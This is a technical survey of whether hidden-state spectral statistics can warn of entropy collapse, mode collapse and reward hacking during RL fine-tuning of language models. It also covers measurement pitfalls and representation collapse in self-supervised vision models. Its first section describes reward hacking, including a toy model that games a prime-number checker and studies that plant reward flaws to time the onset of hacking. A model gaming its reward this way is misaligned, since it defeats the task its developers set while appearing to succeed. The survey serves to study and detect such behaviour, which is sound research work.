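# Spectral statistics of hidden states as early warnings during RL fine-tuning

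## The failures of RL fine-tuning and what counts as an early warning

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to make models more useful in conversation and better at mathematics, programming and using tools. But it can also cause a model's answers to lose their variety, make its choice of each next word almost fixed, or lead it to learn to score well without doing the task.

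Researchers look for signs of failure inside the network as well as in its output. For each token of text (a word or part of a word), every layer of a language model computes a vector of activations called a hidden state. The spectrum of these hidden states is the set of eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, computed over many tokens, and it shows how much the hidden states vary along different directions. Effective rank uses the spectrum to estimate how many directions are in use, and anisotropy measures how strongly the hidden states point in the same direction. If a model's hidden states narrowed to fewer directions before its answers got worse, developers could treat a falling effective rank as a signal to stop or change the run. Testing whether this happens requires exact definitions of the failures and of a warning.

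### How the training works

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples a token from these probabilities and appends it to the text. In RL terms the model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights.

In each training step, the current policy samples one or more complete answers to each prompt in a batch, and every answer receives a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs a set of tests. The algorithm uses the rewards to compute each answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer did than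 expected for its prompt. The update then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one.

Left to itself, the reward could pull the policy towards any text that happens to score well. Many recipes therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard RLHF objective as

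$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer and $r$ the reward. The second term is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model, with no penalty at $\beta = 0$.

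Most language-model runs in this field use one of three algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will receive, and derives the advantage from the gap between the actual and predicted reward. It also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further on that batch does not improve the objective.

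Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but does not use a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the rest, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the policy gradient.

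Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the model generates no answers during training.

### Entropy collapse, mode collapse and reward hacking

Token entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. At position $t$, with $p_t(v)$ the probability of token $v$,

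$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. Training software averages it over all positions in all sampled answers. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in this average during training, until nearly every choice is certain. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the model then stops exploring new lines of reasoning and may settle too early on a mediocre strategy.

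Mode collapse occurs at the level of whole answers, when the model concentrates on a few of the acceptable ones. In reward hacking, the model gets high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

A toy example shows how these failures differ. Suppose the prompt is "Name one prime number below ten and explain why it is prime", and the checking program only looks for a 2, 3, 5 or 7 somewhere in the text. A model that always picks 7 but words its explanation differently each time has undergone mode collapse, even though its token entropy is still substantial. A second model recites a fixed explanation of 200 tokens and fills in one of the four primes with equal probability. Its entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ at that one position and zero elsewhere, an average of 0.007 per token, but it still produces all four answers. A third model lists the digits from 1 to 9 in an order that keeps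 changing, with varied filler text in between. Its entropy is high, no two of its answers look alike, and it earns full reward every time without doing what the prompt asked.

Similar divergences occur in real runs, where token entropy can rise while the final answers become less varied. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics problems, drawing 32 answers to each. In one model, ProRL, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. This is not mode collapse in the strict sense, because most such problems have one right answer and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Token entropy and diversity can also fall together. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy of the first token fell steadily during RL, and the diversity of outputs fell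 with it while the reward rose.

Lost variety often shows up in pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a question that the model solves with probability $s$ per attempt, pass@k equals $1-(1-s)^k$. A model that solves each of two questions one time in ten has an average pass@1 of 10% and an average pass@100 close to 100%. If training leaves it always solving one question and never the other, average pass@1 rises to 50% and average pass@100 falls to 50%. Wu and colleagues found this kind of reversal on a leg-counting puzzle. With one attempt per question, ProRL succeeded on 28% of questions, compared with 4% for the model it started from. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL reached 30% and the starting model 40%.

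### A coding run that collapsed in 30 steps

Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes an extreme case. Qwen3-14B was trained to fix real software bugs by issuing commands in an isolated computing environment. The roughly 280 tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of problems reported on GitHub. The reward was 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise, and training used plain GRPO with no KL penalty. Within 30 steps, token entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03. Outputs shrank to about four tokens, though a repair might take many lines of code. The job kept running without an error message.

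Verma attributes the failure to the scarcity of successes. A model of this size rarely fixes a bug that involves a whole project, so most groups of answers scored all zeros and gave no learning signal. The updates therefore depended on a few noisy successes, and nothing kept the policy near its starting point. The next run added a KL penalty and limited updates to the tokens that were narrowing the distribution fastest, and it did not fail. Because that run introduced both changes at once, the comparison does not show which of them mattered.

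A collapse this fast is a practical problem for any monitor. A team that analysed hidden states only at checkpoints saved every 50 steps would have missed it entirely. It is also unclear whether entropy gave any warning, because Verma reports the fall in entropy and the four-token outputs as one collapse and does not say at which step the outputs began to shorten.

### What counts as an early warning

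The cases in the following sections all face the same test:

1. The failure has a definition in terms of behaviour, independent of the statistic.
2. The statistic moves before the failure, by a stated number of training steps, the lead time.
3. It does not trigger on healthy runs.
4. It works on runs that played no part in setting its threshold.
5. It adds something to the signals that training software already logs: reward, token entropy, KL divergence from the reference model, answer length and gradient norm (the overall size of the update).

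An independent definition is hard to get because reward hacking has no obvious first step. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a flaw in the reward. They trained a small model on scores from an AI judge and added a bonus for a useless feature, such as self-praise. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the gap between the scores with and without the bonus had passed one threshold and the share of high-scoring answers showing the feature had passed another. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. Across the twelve pairs of thresholds they tried, the onset in one setting ranged from step 301 to step 443, so a claimed lead of 50 steps would mean little in that setting.

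A decent detector can also give almost no advance warning, as *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) shows. The paper studies ordinary fine-tuning on examples, without RL, and a failure in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. The alarm was a classifier's prediction that the rate of bad behaviour had passed 6%. In the runs where both the alarm and the danger occurred, the alarm came before the danger 4 times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and after it 4 times.

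Warning signs need to be checked against healthy runs because a statistic can also change when training is going well. Verma stopped one run when its entropy fell below a threshold, but after it was resumed, it achieved the best held-out validation results in its group. Jin and colleagues found no stable link between entropy and average accuracy across benchmarks, with rank correlations ranging from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test.

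Two numbers describe how well a statistic separates failing runs from healthy ones. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher on the statistic than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that set off the alarm, and unlike the AUC, it depends on the threshold chosen.

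In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well failures can be predicted from ordinary training logs, using 100 failed runs and 200 matched healthy ones. Large language models that read the logs reached an AUC of 0.73 when the failure was 2% of the training budget away, and 0.61 to 0.67 when it was 10% away. With false alarms allowed on up to one in five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures. In this sample, that means 41 failures caught and up to 40 false alarms. If only one run in twenty failed, false alarms could outnumber true ones by about nine to one. A threshold on KL divergence did better, but Zhao and colleagues treated it separately because KL divergence had also been used to label 38 of the 100 failed runs as failures.

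The best monitor was a set of decision trees fitted to simple features of the logged curves. It did slightly better than language models that could also read the run's configuration and code. Any spectral statistic should be expected to match or beat this monitor. Hidden states may hold information that the logs lack, but a study has to show this by testing the statistic and the monitor on the same runs.

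Alarm thresholds also need to be tested on fresh runs. In experiments with a search agent, a model that answers questions by calling a search tool, Verma noticed that the number of search turns per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma proposed an alarm at 1.5 times the normal number of turns, but based it on those same runs and calls it a rule of thumb. Results from one training recipe may not apply to another. *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 RL runs on coding problems, found that a model's initial tendency to hack does not alone determine when hacking begins, because the training recipe and chance also matter.

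### Warnings within a single answer

Some researchers use "early warning" for a much shorter span. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied answers that repeat themselves in a loop until they hit the length limit. They fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to the hidden state at each token, and set the alarm threshold on separate validation answers so that at most 5% of the healthy ones triggered it. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began on two of the three models, and after it began on the third.

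Such a warning leaves time to stop or restart one answer. Each training step covers a whole batch of answers, and a warning about training has to arrive many steps before the failure, while the team can still return to an earlier checkpoint or change the settings. Unlike effective rank, the probes also need labelled examples of the failure before they can detect it.

The study's lesson that a high AUC doesn't guarantee early warning holds at both scales. Every looping answer runs to the length limit, so a rule based only on length achieved a nearly perfect AUC, though it can never give a warning. In one model, probes on every layer had an AUC above 0.96, but the share of the 256 tokens before the loop that they flagged was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by AUC and found that the ranking agreed only weakly with the share of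 those tokens each probe flagged.

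## How the spectrum of hidden states is measured

Two teams can run the same checkpoint on the same texts and report different effective ranks if they choose different formulas, layers or tokens. Some of these choices only change the scale of the result, but others can make a statistic fall during a run even though the hidden states have not narrowed, or hide a narrowing that did occur.

### From hidden states to variance shares

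A researcher passes $n$ inputs through the model and records one hidden state for each at a chosen layer. Each hidden state has $d$ activations. In the Llama 3 model that Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, examined, $d$ is 4,096. Stacking the hidden states as rows gives a matrix $H$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Subtracting each column's mean moves the centre of the cloud of points to the origin, and the covariance matrix is then

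$$C = \frac{1}{n}\,(H-\bar H)^\top (H-\bar H)$$

where every row of $\bar H$ is the mean hidden state. The diagonal of $C$ holds the variance of each activation, and the other entries show how pairs of activations vary together.

The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions in the space of activations, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. Two activations that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, for example, have eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. The first belongs to the direction in which they rise together, which holds 90% of the variance. Dividing every eigenvalue by the total gives the variance shares:

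$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Software often gets the same numbers from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the centred matrix $H-\bar H$, using $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/n$.

### Counting the directions in use

Three statistics turn the shares into a number of directions:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

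$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $p_1$ the largest share. If $k$ directions have equal shares and the rest have none, all three statistics equal $k$. They differ when the shares are uneven, as an example with four directions shows:

| Variance shares | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
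|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 1.43 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Effective rank is higher for the first spectrum, and the other two statistics are higher for the second. If training moved the hidden states from the second spectrum to the first, they would appear to spread out when measured by effective rank but to narrow when measured by the participation ratio. The three small shares cause this disagreement. Squaring reduces each of them from 0.1 to 0.01, compared with 0.49 for the large share, so they hardly affect the participation ratio, but they contribute almost three quarters of the entropy used to calculate effective rank.

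Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, places the three counts in one family:

$$N_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Effective rank is the limit as $q$ approaches 1, the participation ratio is the case $q=2$, and stable rank is the limit as $q$ goes to infinity. A higher $q$ gives more weight to the largest shares, so stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio, which never exceeds effective rank. The three measures can differ widely. For 30 personality scores from 617,180 people, Del Giudice got 17.5 dimensions with the formula for effective rank, 10.8 with the one for the participation ratio and 4.4 with the one for stable rank. Del Giudice recommends effective rank for general use and advises against the count that corresponds to stable rank, because that count ignores everything beyond the largest eigenvalue.

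Some evidence suggests that the smaller directions matter in language models too. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) removed the ten largest directions from the hidden states of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. Its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.6%, but fell to 15.5% when they kept only those ten directions. A statistic that depends mostly on the top few directions could therefore miss damage to the rest. However, a high effective rank doesn't prove that the hidden states contain useful information. Random noise weakens the correlations between activations and, as Del Giudice points out, raises the effective rank.

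The decay exponent describes the shape of the spectrum instead of counting directions. It assumes that the eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, follow a power law:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

A power-law spectrum is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on a plot of $\ln\lambda_i$ against $\ln i$, so researchers estimate $\alpha$ by fitting a line. A larger exponent means variance is more concentrated. With four directions, an exponent of 1 gives an effective rank of 3.46 and an exponent of 2 gives 2.43. Li and colleagues point out that the exponent, unlike effective rank, does not change with the number of activations per hidden state, which makes it easier to compare models of different widths. But one slope summarises a spectrum well only if the spectrum is close to a power law. Neither spectrum in the table is, so the fitted exponent would depend on which eigenvalues the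 fit included.

Average cosine similarity, the usual measure of anisotropy, does not use the eigenvalues at all. It is the mean cosine of the angle between two hidden states, over all pairs:

$$\overline{\cos} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

It is 1 when all hidden states point in the same direction and close to 0 when their directions are spread evenly.

### Two formulas under one name

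Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced effective rank for signal processing in *The Effective Rank*. They divide the singular values of any matrix by their sum, then take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. The result depends on which matrix is used. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so the first spectrum in the table gives an effective rank of 2.56. The singular values of the matrix of hidden states are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the same data give 3.58.

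Both versions are in use, sometimes under the same name. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed effective rank for judging image models without labelled data, and computed it from the singular values of the data matrix. Li and colleagues also call their statistic RankMe, but compute it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Identical hidden states may therefore have a value of 300 in one paper and 200 in another.

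The choice of convention can also reverse a comparison. A spectrum with its variance spread evenly over three directions has an effective rank of 3 under either convention. The effective rank of the first spectrum in the table is 2.56 under one convention and 3.58 under the other, so which of the two spectra is wider depends on the convention. Even when the convention is the same, Garrido and colleagues advise using the statistic only to compare runs of the same training method, because other things besides rank also affect a model's performance.

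### Layers, tokens and texts

The spectrum depends on which layer is measured. Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio of Llama 3's hidden states rises towards the middle layers and then falls. Many studies use only the last layer, whose hidden state directly determines the probabilities of the next token. Li and colleagues checked other layers during pretraining and saw the same phases of narrowing and widening throughout the network. The layers may not change together during RL fine-tuning, and a study that reports only one layer cannot test whether they do.

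Researchers also differ in how they turn a text of many tokens into rows of the matrix. Li and colleagues use the hidden state of each text's last token as one row, so the spectrum shows how texts differ from one another. Tang and Yang (2025), in *SR-GRPO*, use every token of a single answer, so the spectrum shows how the hidden state varies within that answer. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) describes a variant of RankMe that adds up all the vectors in a recording to make a single row. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. If a model came to give the same long, varied answer to every prompt, the spectrum across last tokens could shrink to almost nothing while the spectrum within each answer stayed wide.

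Researchers must also choose which text to run the model on. If they use the same test text for every checkpoint, any change in the spectrum must come from the network. If they use each checkpoint's own answers, the text changes too, and a model that has started to repeat itself will produce similar hidden states because it is reading similar sentences, even if it could still represent other text as well as before. A statistic computed on the model's own answers may therefore fall because the answers have already lost their variety. In that case, counting distinct answers would give a warning just as early with less computation.

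Tang and Yang separate the two effects in the opposite way. A frozen copy of the original model processes the answers of the model in training, so any change must come from the text. They use the stable rank of each answer as its reward, and they froze the copy so that the model in training could not raise its reward by altering its own hidden states. On a benchmark of paired answers processed by Qwen3-8B, the preferred answer had the higher stable rank in 84% of pairs. This result concerns the quality of individual answers, and gives no reason to expect that stable rank on a fixed text would show whether a training run is going well.

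A fixed text may differ too much from the training task to show what RL changed. Li and colleagues use passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. If RL on mathematics changed only how a model represents mathematical problems, the hidden states for these passages might change little. A careful study would also include a fixed set of prompts from the training task.

The spectrum depends on whether the hidden states are centred, meaning that their mean is subtracted first. Li and colleagues assume centred hidden states, while Garrido and colleagues and Tang and Yang apply their formulas without a step that subtracts the mean. Without centring, the mean counts as variation, so a shift shared by all inputs can look like a collapse onto one direction, even though the centred spectrum would be unchanged.

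### Sample count and answer length

A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ samples has at most $n-1$ eigenvalues above zero. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 activations, at least 3,097 eigenvalues are exactly zero, regardless of the model. Small samples also make the large remaining eigenvalues too large and the small ones too small, so counts of directions tend to be too low.

Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule for the participation ratio. If the true value is $\gamma$ and a researcher records $Q$ neurons on $P$ samples, the measured value satisfies

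$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The middle term matters in brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons. In a language model the researcher can read every activation, so the number of samples is the main concern. Suppose the true participation ratio falls from 200 to 100 during a run, and a team measures it on 100 texts. With the middle term left out, the measured value falls only from 67 to 50. This is a decline of about 25% instead of 50%, so a threshold set at a 30% decline would not trigger.

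The same rule implies that answer length could create a false trend. If a team computed the participation ratio over the tokens of each answer and the underlying value stayed at 50, answers of 400 tokens would give about 44 and answers of 40 tokens about 22. These figures are only rough, because the rule assumes independent samples and neighbouring tokens are not independent. Answer length also puts a strict limit on effective rank. Roy and Vetterli proved that effective rank cannot exceed the ordinary rank of the matrix, which cannot exceed its number of rows, here the number of tokens. For the four-token answers in Verma's collapsed coding run, effective rank is therefore at most four, even if the network is undamaged. A plot of effective rank from that run would have shown a large drop but given the team no information beyond answer length.

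Using the same number of tokens from every answer removes much of this problem. Tang and Yang identified the preferred answer from stable rank almost as accurately when they used only 512 tokens. A team would still have to drop answers shorter than the chosen length or analyse them separately.

There are two kinds of correction for small samples. The first is for the participation ratio, which is a ratio of two averages, each taken over products of activations from several samples. Chun and colleagues traced the bias to products that include the same sample more than once, which are common when samples are few, and their estimator leaves them out. On artificial data with a true participation ratio of 50, it gave values close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes. They also tested it on Llama 3 with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the standard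 formula gave values that were much too low, though it preserved the overall rise and fall across layers. The second correction, which Del Giudice describes, shrinks the large eigenvalues and raises the small ones to undo the distortion, then applies the usual formulas. It also works for effective rank.

The simpler solution is to use more samples. Li and colleagues say about 10,000 are needed, and they used 15,000 texts of up to 512 tokens. The pattern they found in pretraining remained when they varied the number of samples and the length of the texts. But effective rank doubled or tripled during one phase of pretraining, and a change that large is easy to detect, so their results don't show that the method can detect a decline of a few percent during RL.

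Measuring the spectrum takes modest compute for an occasional checkpoint, but this adds up when a monitor repeats the measurement throughout training. Each measurement requires running thousands of texts through the model, and the compute for the spectral calculation grows with the square of the hidden state's width. Token entropy and answer length, by contrast, are already in the training logs.

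### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

Interest in anisotropy came from research on word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. Early methods gave each word one vector. Later models computed a new vector for each occurrence, based on the surrounding sentence. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared three such models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, by sampling 1,000 word occurrences and computing their average cosine similarity at each layer. If the vectors pointed in all directions equally, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer.

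A similarity of 0.95 between two occurrences of the same word is high in a model where random words average 0, but if random words average 0.99, the two occurrences are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words from each of the other similarity measurements. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found far more anisotropy in GPT-2 and XLNet than in BERT and ELECTRA, so this baseline also varies between kinds of model. No single cosine value can serve as a danger threshold for all models, and a monitor would have to compare each model with its own starting point.

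Cosine similarity and effective rank measure different things, although researchers use the word "anisotropic" for both. If all hidden states have length one and the sample is large, their average cosine similarity equals the squared length of their mean. It therefore mostly reflects how far the cloud of points lies from the origin, while the effective rank of a centred spectrum reflects the cloud's shape. A cloud can lie far from the origin and still spread in every direction around its centre, which makes both cosine similarity and effective rank high. If half the hidden states point one way along a line and half point the opposite way, their average cosine similarity is about 0, as it would be for an even spread, but their effective rank is 1.

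Ethayarajh also measured the share of variance along the first principal component. This is the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all squared singular values, which is the reciprocal of stable rank. It reflects only how much the largest direction dominates.

A few unusual activations can dominate all of these measures. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that a small number of outlier dimensions largely determine cosine similarity in contextual language models. For example, if hidden states have 4,096 activations, each randomly +1 or −1, the cosine between two of them is close to 0. If the same activation is instead 100 in every hidden state, it contributes 10,000 to the dot product of any two vectors, while the squared length of each vector is 14,095. The cosine rises to about 0.71, even though the other 4,095 activations are as varied as before.

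Centring removes an outlier that is the same for every input, but not one that varies. If the unusual activation is 0 for half the inputs and 100 for the other half, its variance is 2,500, against 1 for each of the others, so it accounts for 38% of the total variance. The participation ratio drops from 4,096 to about 7, and effective rank to about 340. Both drops look like a severe collapse, and the first like an almost total one, although only one activation in 4,096 has changed.

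Dividing each activation by its own standard deviation before computing the spectrum solves this problem, since every activation then has the same variance. In the example, both statistics return to 4,096. But this rescaling removes real differences in scale, which may affect what the model does. Reporting the spectrum with and without rescaling would show whether a decline comes from the whole hidden state or from a few activations.

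### Spectra of the weights

Researchers also compute spectra of the network's weights, which requires no input text. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches its input along different directions. The spectrum of the weights is easy to confuse with the spectrum of hidden states, but the two can behave very differently.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained two models with supervised fine-tuning and then PPO on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. During the RL stage, the Llama model's success rate under changed rules rose from 9.0% to 15.4%, but the singular values of the attention matrices they examined barely changed, by at most about 0.005. They had changed just as little during supervised fine-tuning. The paper, an early draft, attributes the changes in performance to rotations of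 the singular vectors, the directions along which a matrix stretches its input.

Rotating a layer's weight matrix can substantially change the spectrum of its hidden states, even though the matrix's singular values stay the same. Suppose a layer receives inputs with a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and its weight matrix doubles the first axis and leaves the second alone. The outputs have variances of 16 and 1, and an effective rank of 1.25. If training rotates the matrix so that it doubles the second axis instead, the outputs have variances of 4 and 4, and an effective rank of 2. The matrix's singular values are 2 and 1 in both cases. Stable weight spectra therefore don't show that the hidden states are stable.

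Another line of work looks at the weight update, the difference between a weight matrix after RL and before it. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest singular direction of each update, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the original model. This recovered about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average.

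The top direction of an RL update, once scaled up, is enough on its own to reproduce the gain in performance. But the update is not close to rank-one, because most of it lies in other directions. In models trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the top direction made up only 19.3% of the size of the update, compared with 7.7% in supervised fine-tuning.

Even a truly rank-one update would not imply that the hidden states had collapsed. Adding $uv^\top$ to a layer's weights moves its output for an input $x$ by $(v^\top x)\,u$, so every output moves along $u$ by an amount that depends on the input. If $v^\top x$ is about the same for all inputs, the outputs all shift by about the same amount and the centred spectrum barely changes. If it varies widely, the update adds variance along $u$, and effective rank may fall. A researcher has to run text through the model to find out which happened.

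Cai and colleagues found that the top direction of the updates changes almost linearly as training proceeds, which could be useful for forecasting. In one DAPO run, they extrapolated from the first 40% of training and reached an average score of 53.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for the fully trained model. They suggest that this regularity could help to monitor training, but their experiments use it to speed up successful runs, not to predict failures.

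## Collapsed representations in self-supervised vision models

Effective rank and the decay exponent first came into wide use as quality measures for image models that learn without labels. These models can collapse, meaning that they give different images vectors that are too similar. Because researchers had no labels to check against, they looked for signs of collapse in the spectrum.

A common form of self-supervised learning makes two views of each image, for example by cropping it in two places and changing the colours, and trains a network to compute similar vectors for both. Within this network, an encoder turns each view into a hidden state, and a smaller network called the projector turns the hidden state into an embedding, the vector that the training objective compares. After training, developers usually discard the projector and use the encoder for other tasks. To test the encoder,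 they fit a linear probe to its hidden states using labelled images and measure how accurately the probe classifies new images.

### Complete and dimensional collapse

Suppose the objective is only to minimise the average squared distance between the two embeddings of an image, $\|z-z'\|^2$. In complete collapse, the network gives every image the same vector, which achieves the lowest possible loss, zero, even though the network has learned nothing.

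Training methods avoid collapse in several ways. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR push the embeddings of different images apart. VICReg and Barlow Twins penalise strong correlations between activations. SimSiam uses an extra network to predict one view's embedding from the other's, and blocks the gradient through the target branch.

In dimensional collapse, different images still get different vectors, but the vectors vary along only some of the available directions. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can occur even in contrastive methods, which push embeddings apart. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a contrastive method, on ImageNet for 100 epochs, then plotted the singular values of the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings on a logarithmic scale. A number of the singular values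 had dropped to zero.

Jing and colleagues proposed two causes, which they derived for networks without nonlinear steps. The first is strong augmentation, meaning that the two views differ too much. For a single layer with weight matrix $W$, training changes the weights at the rate

$$\dot W = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$$

Here $\hat\Sigma_0$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ is the corresponding covariance for the differences between two views of one image. If the views differ more than the images along some direction, $X$ has a negative eigenvalue. With $X$ held fixed, an eigenvalue of −0.5 makes the weights for that direction shrink as $e^{-0.5t}$, where $t$ is training time. For instance, if the augmentation changed colours more than colours differ between photographs, the network would learn to ignore colour.

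The second cause, implicit regularisation, can produce collapse even with weak augmentation, but requires at least two layers. Jing and colleagues showed that the singular vectors of neighbouring weight matrices line up during training. Each singular value $\sigma_1^k$ of the first matrix then grows at the rate

$$\dot\sigma_1^k = \sigma_1^k(\sigma_2^k)^2\,\big(v_k^\top X v_k\big)$$

where $\sigma_2^k$ is the matching singular value of the second matrix and $v_k$ the direction concerned. If both singular values are 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the last factor is the same, the first direction grows a thousand times faster. The weak directions get left behind, and the embeddings end up with little variance along them.

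The location of the collapse also matters. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a projector, the encoder's hidden states collapsed, but with a projector they did not. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) likewise describes varying degrees of collapse after the projector and none before it. A team that measured only the embeddings, which are the projector's outputs, could therefore find a collapse in a part of the network that is discarded after training.

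### Why collapse alone does not predict accuracy

In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) investigated how much partial collapse reduces accuracy. With a linear probe on ImageNet, SimSiam reached 68.1% accuracy with ResNet-50, a standard image network, but only 30.0% with the smaller ResNet-18. It reached 16.8% with ResNet-34, which is deeper than ResNet-18 but no wider.

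They then trained the two small networks on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, keeping the number of training steps the same. ResNet-18 was most accurate with 5% of the images and ResNet-34 with 10%. Beyond that, more data made the hidden states collapse and accuracy fall, but neither the training loss nor the validation loss showed where accuracy peaked.

Li, Efros and Pathak measured collapse by adding up the singular values from largest to smallest and taking the area under the curve of the running total, as a share of its maximum. The area is close to 0.5 when all singular values are equal and 1 when only one is above zero. Across 22 models, this measure alone explained 21% of the variance in accuracy and the loss alone explained 6%, but a linear formula with both explained 95%.

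The loss and the spectrum are more informative together because collapse makes embeddings easier to predict, which lowers the loss. A low loss can therefore come from either learning or collapse, and even a model that has barely learned the task can have a wide spectrum. The ResNet-18 trained on 5% of the images had collapsed slightly more than the one trained on 1% but was more accurate, which the researchers attribute to its much lower loss. The 95% figure describes how well the formula fits the models used to derive it, so its accuracy on new models could be lower.

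Their measurements during training show why a narrowing spectrum is an unreliable alarm. The best ResNet-18 recipe first trained the model on small chunks of data in sequence, then switched to repeated passes over the full dataset. Collapse began to increase immediately after the switch, yet the run recovered and reached 48.3%, compared with 30.0% for ordinary training. An alarm that stopped runs when the spectrum narrowed could have ended this one before it recovered.

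### Choosing models without labels

Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe, their effective-rank statistic, to choose hyperparameters. They trained 110 ResNet-50 models with five self-supervised methods, including SimCLR, VICReg and DINO, and tested them on 11 datasets. For each hyperparameter, they picked the value that gave the embeddings the highest effective rank, then compared this choice with the one they would have made using ImageNet's labels.

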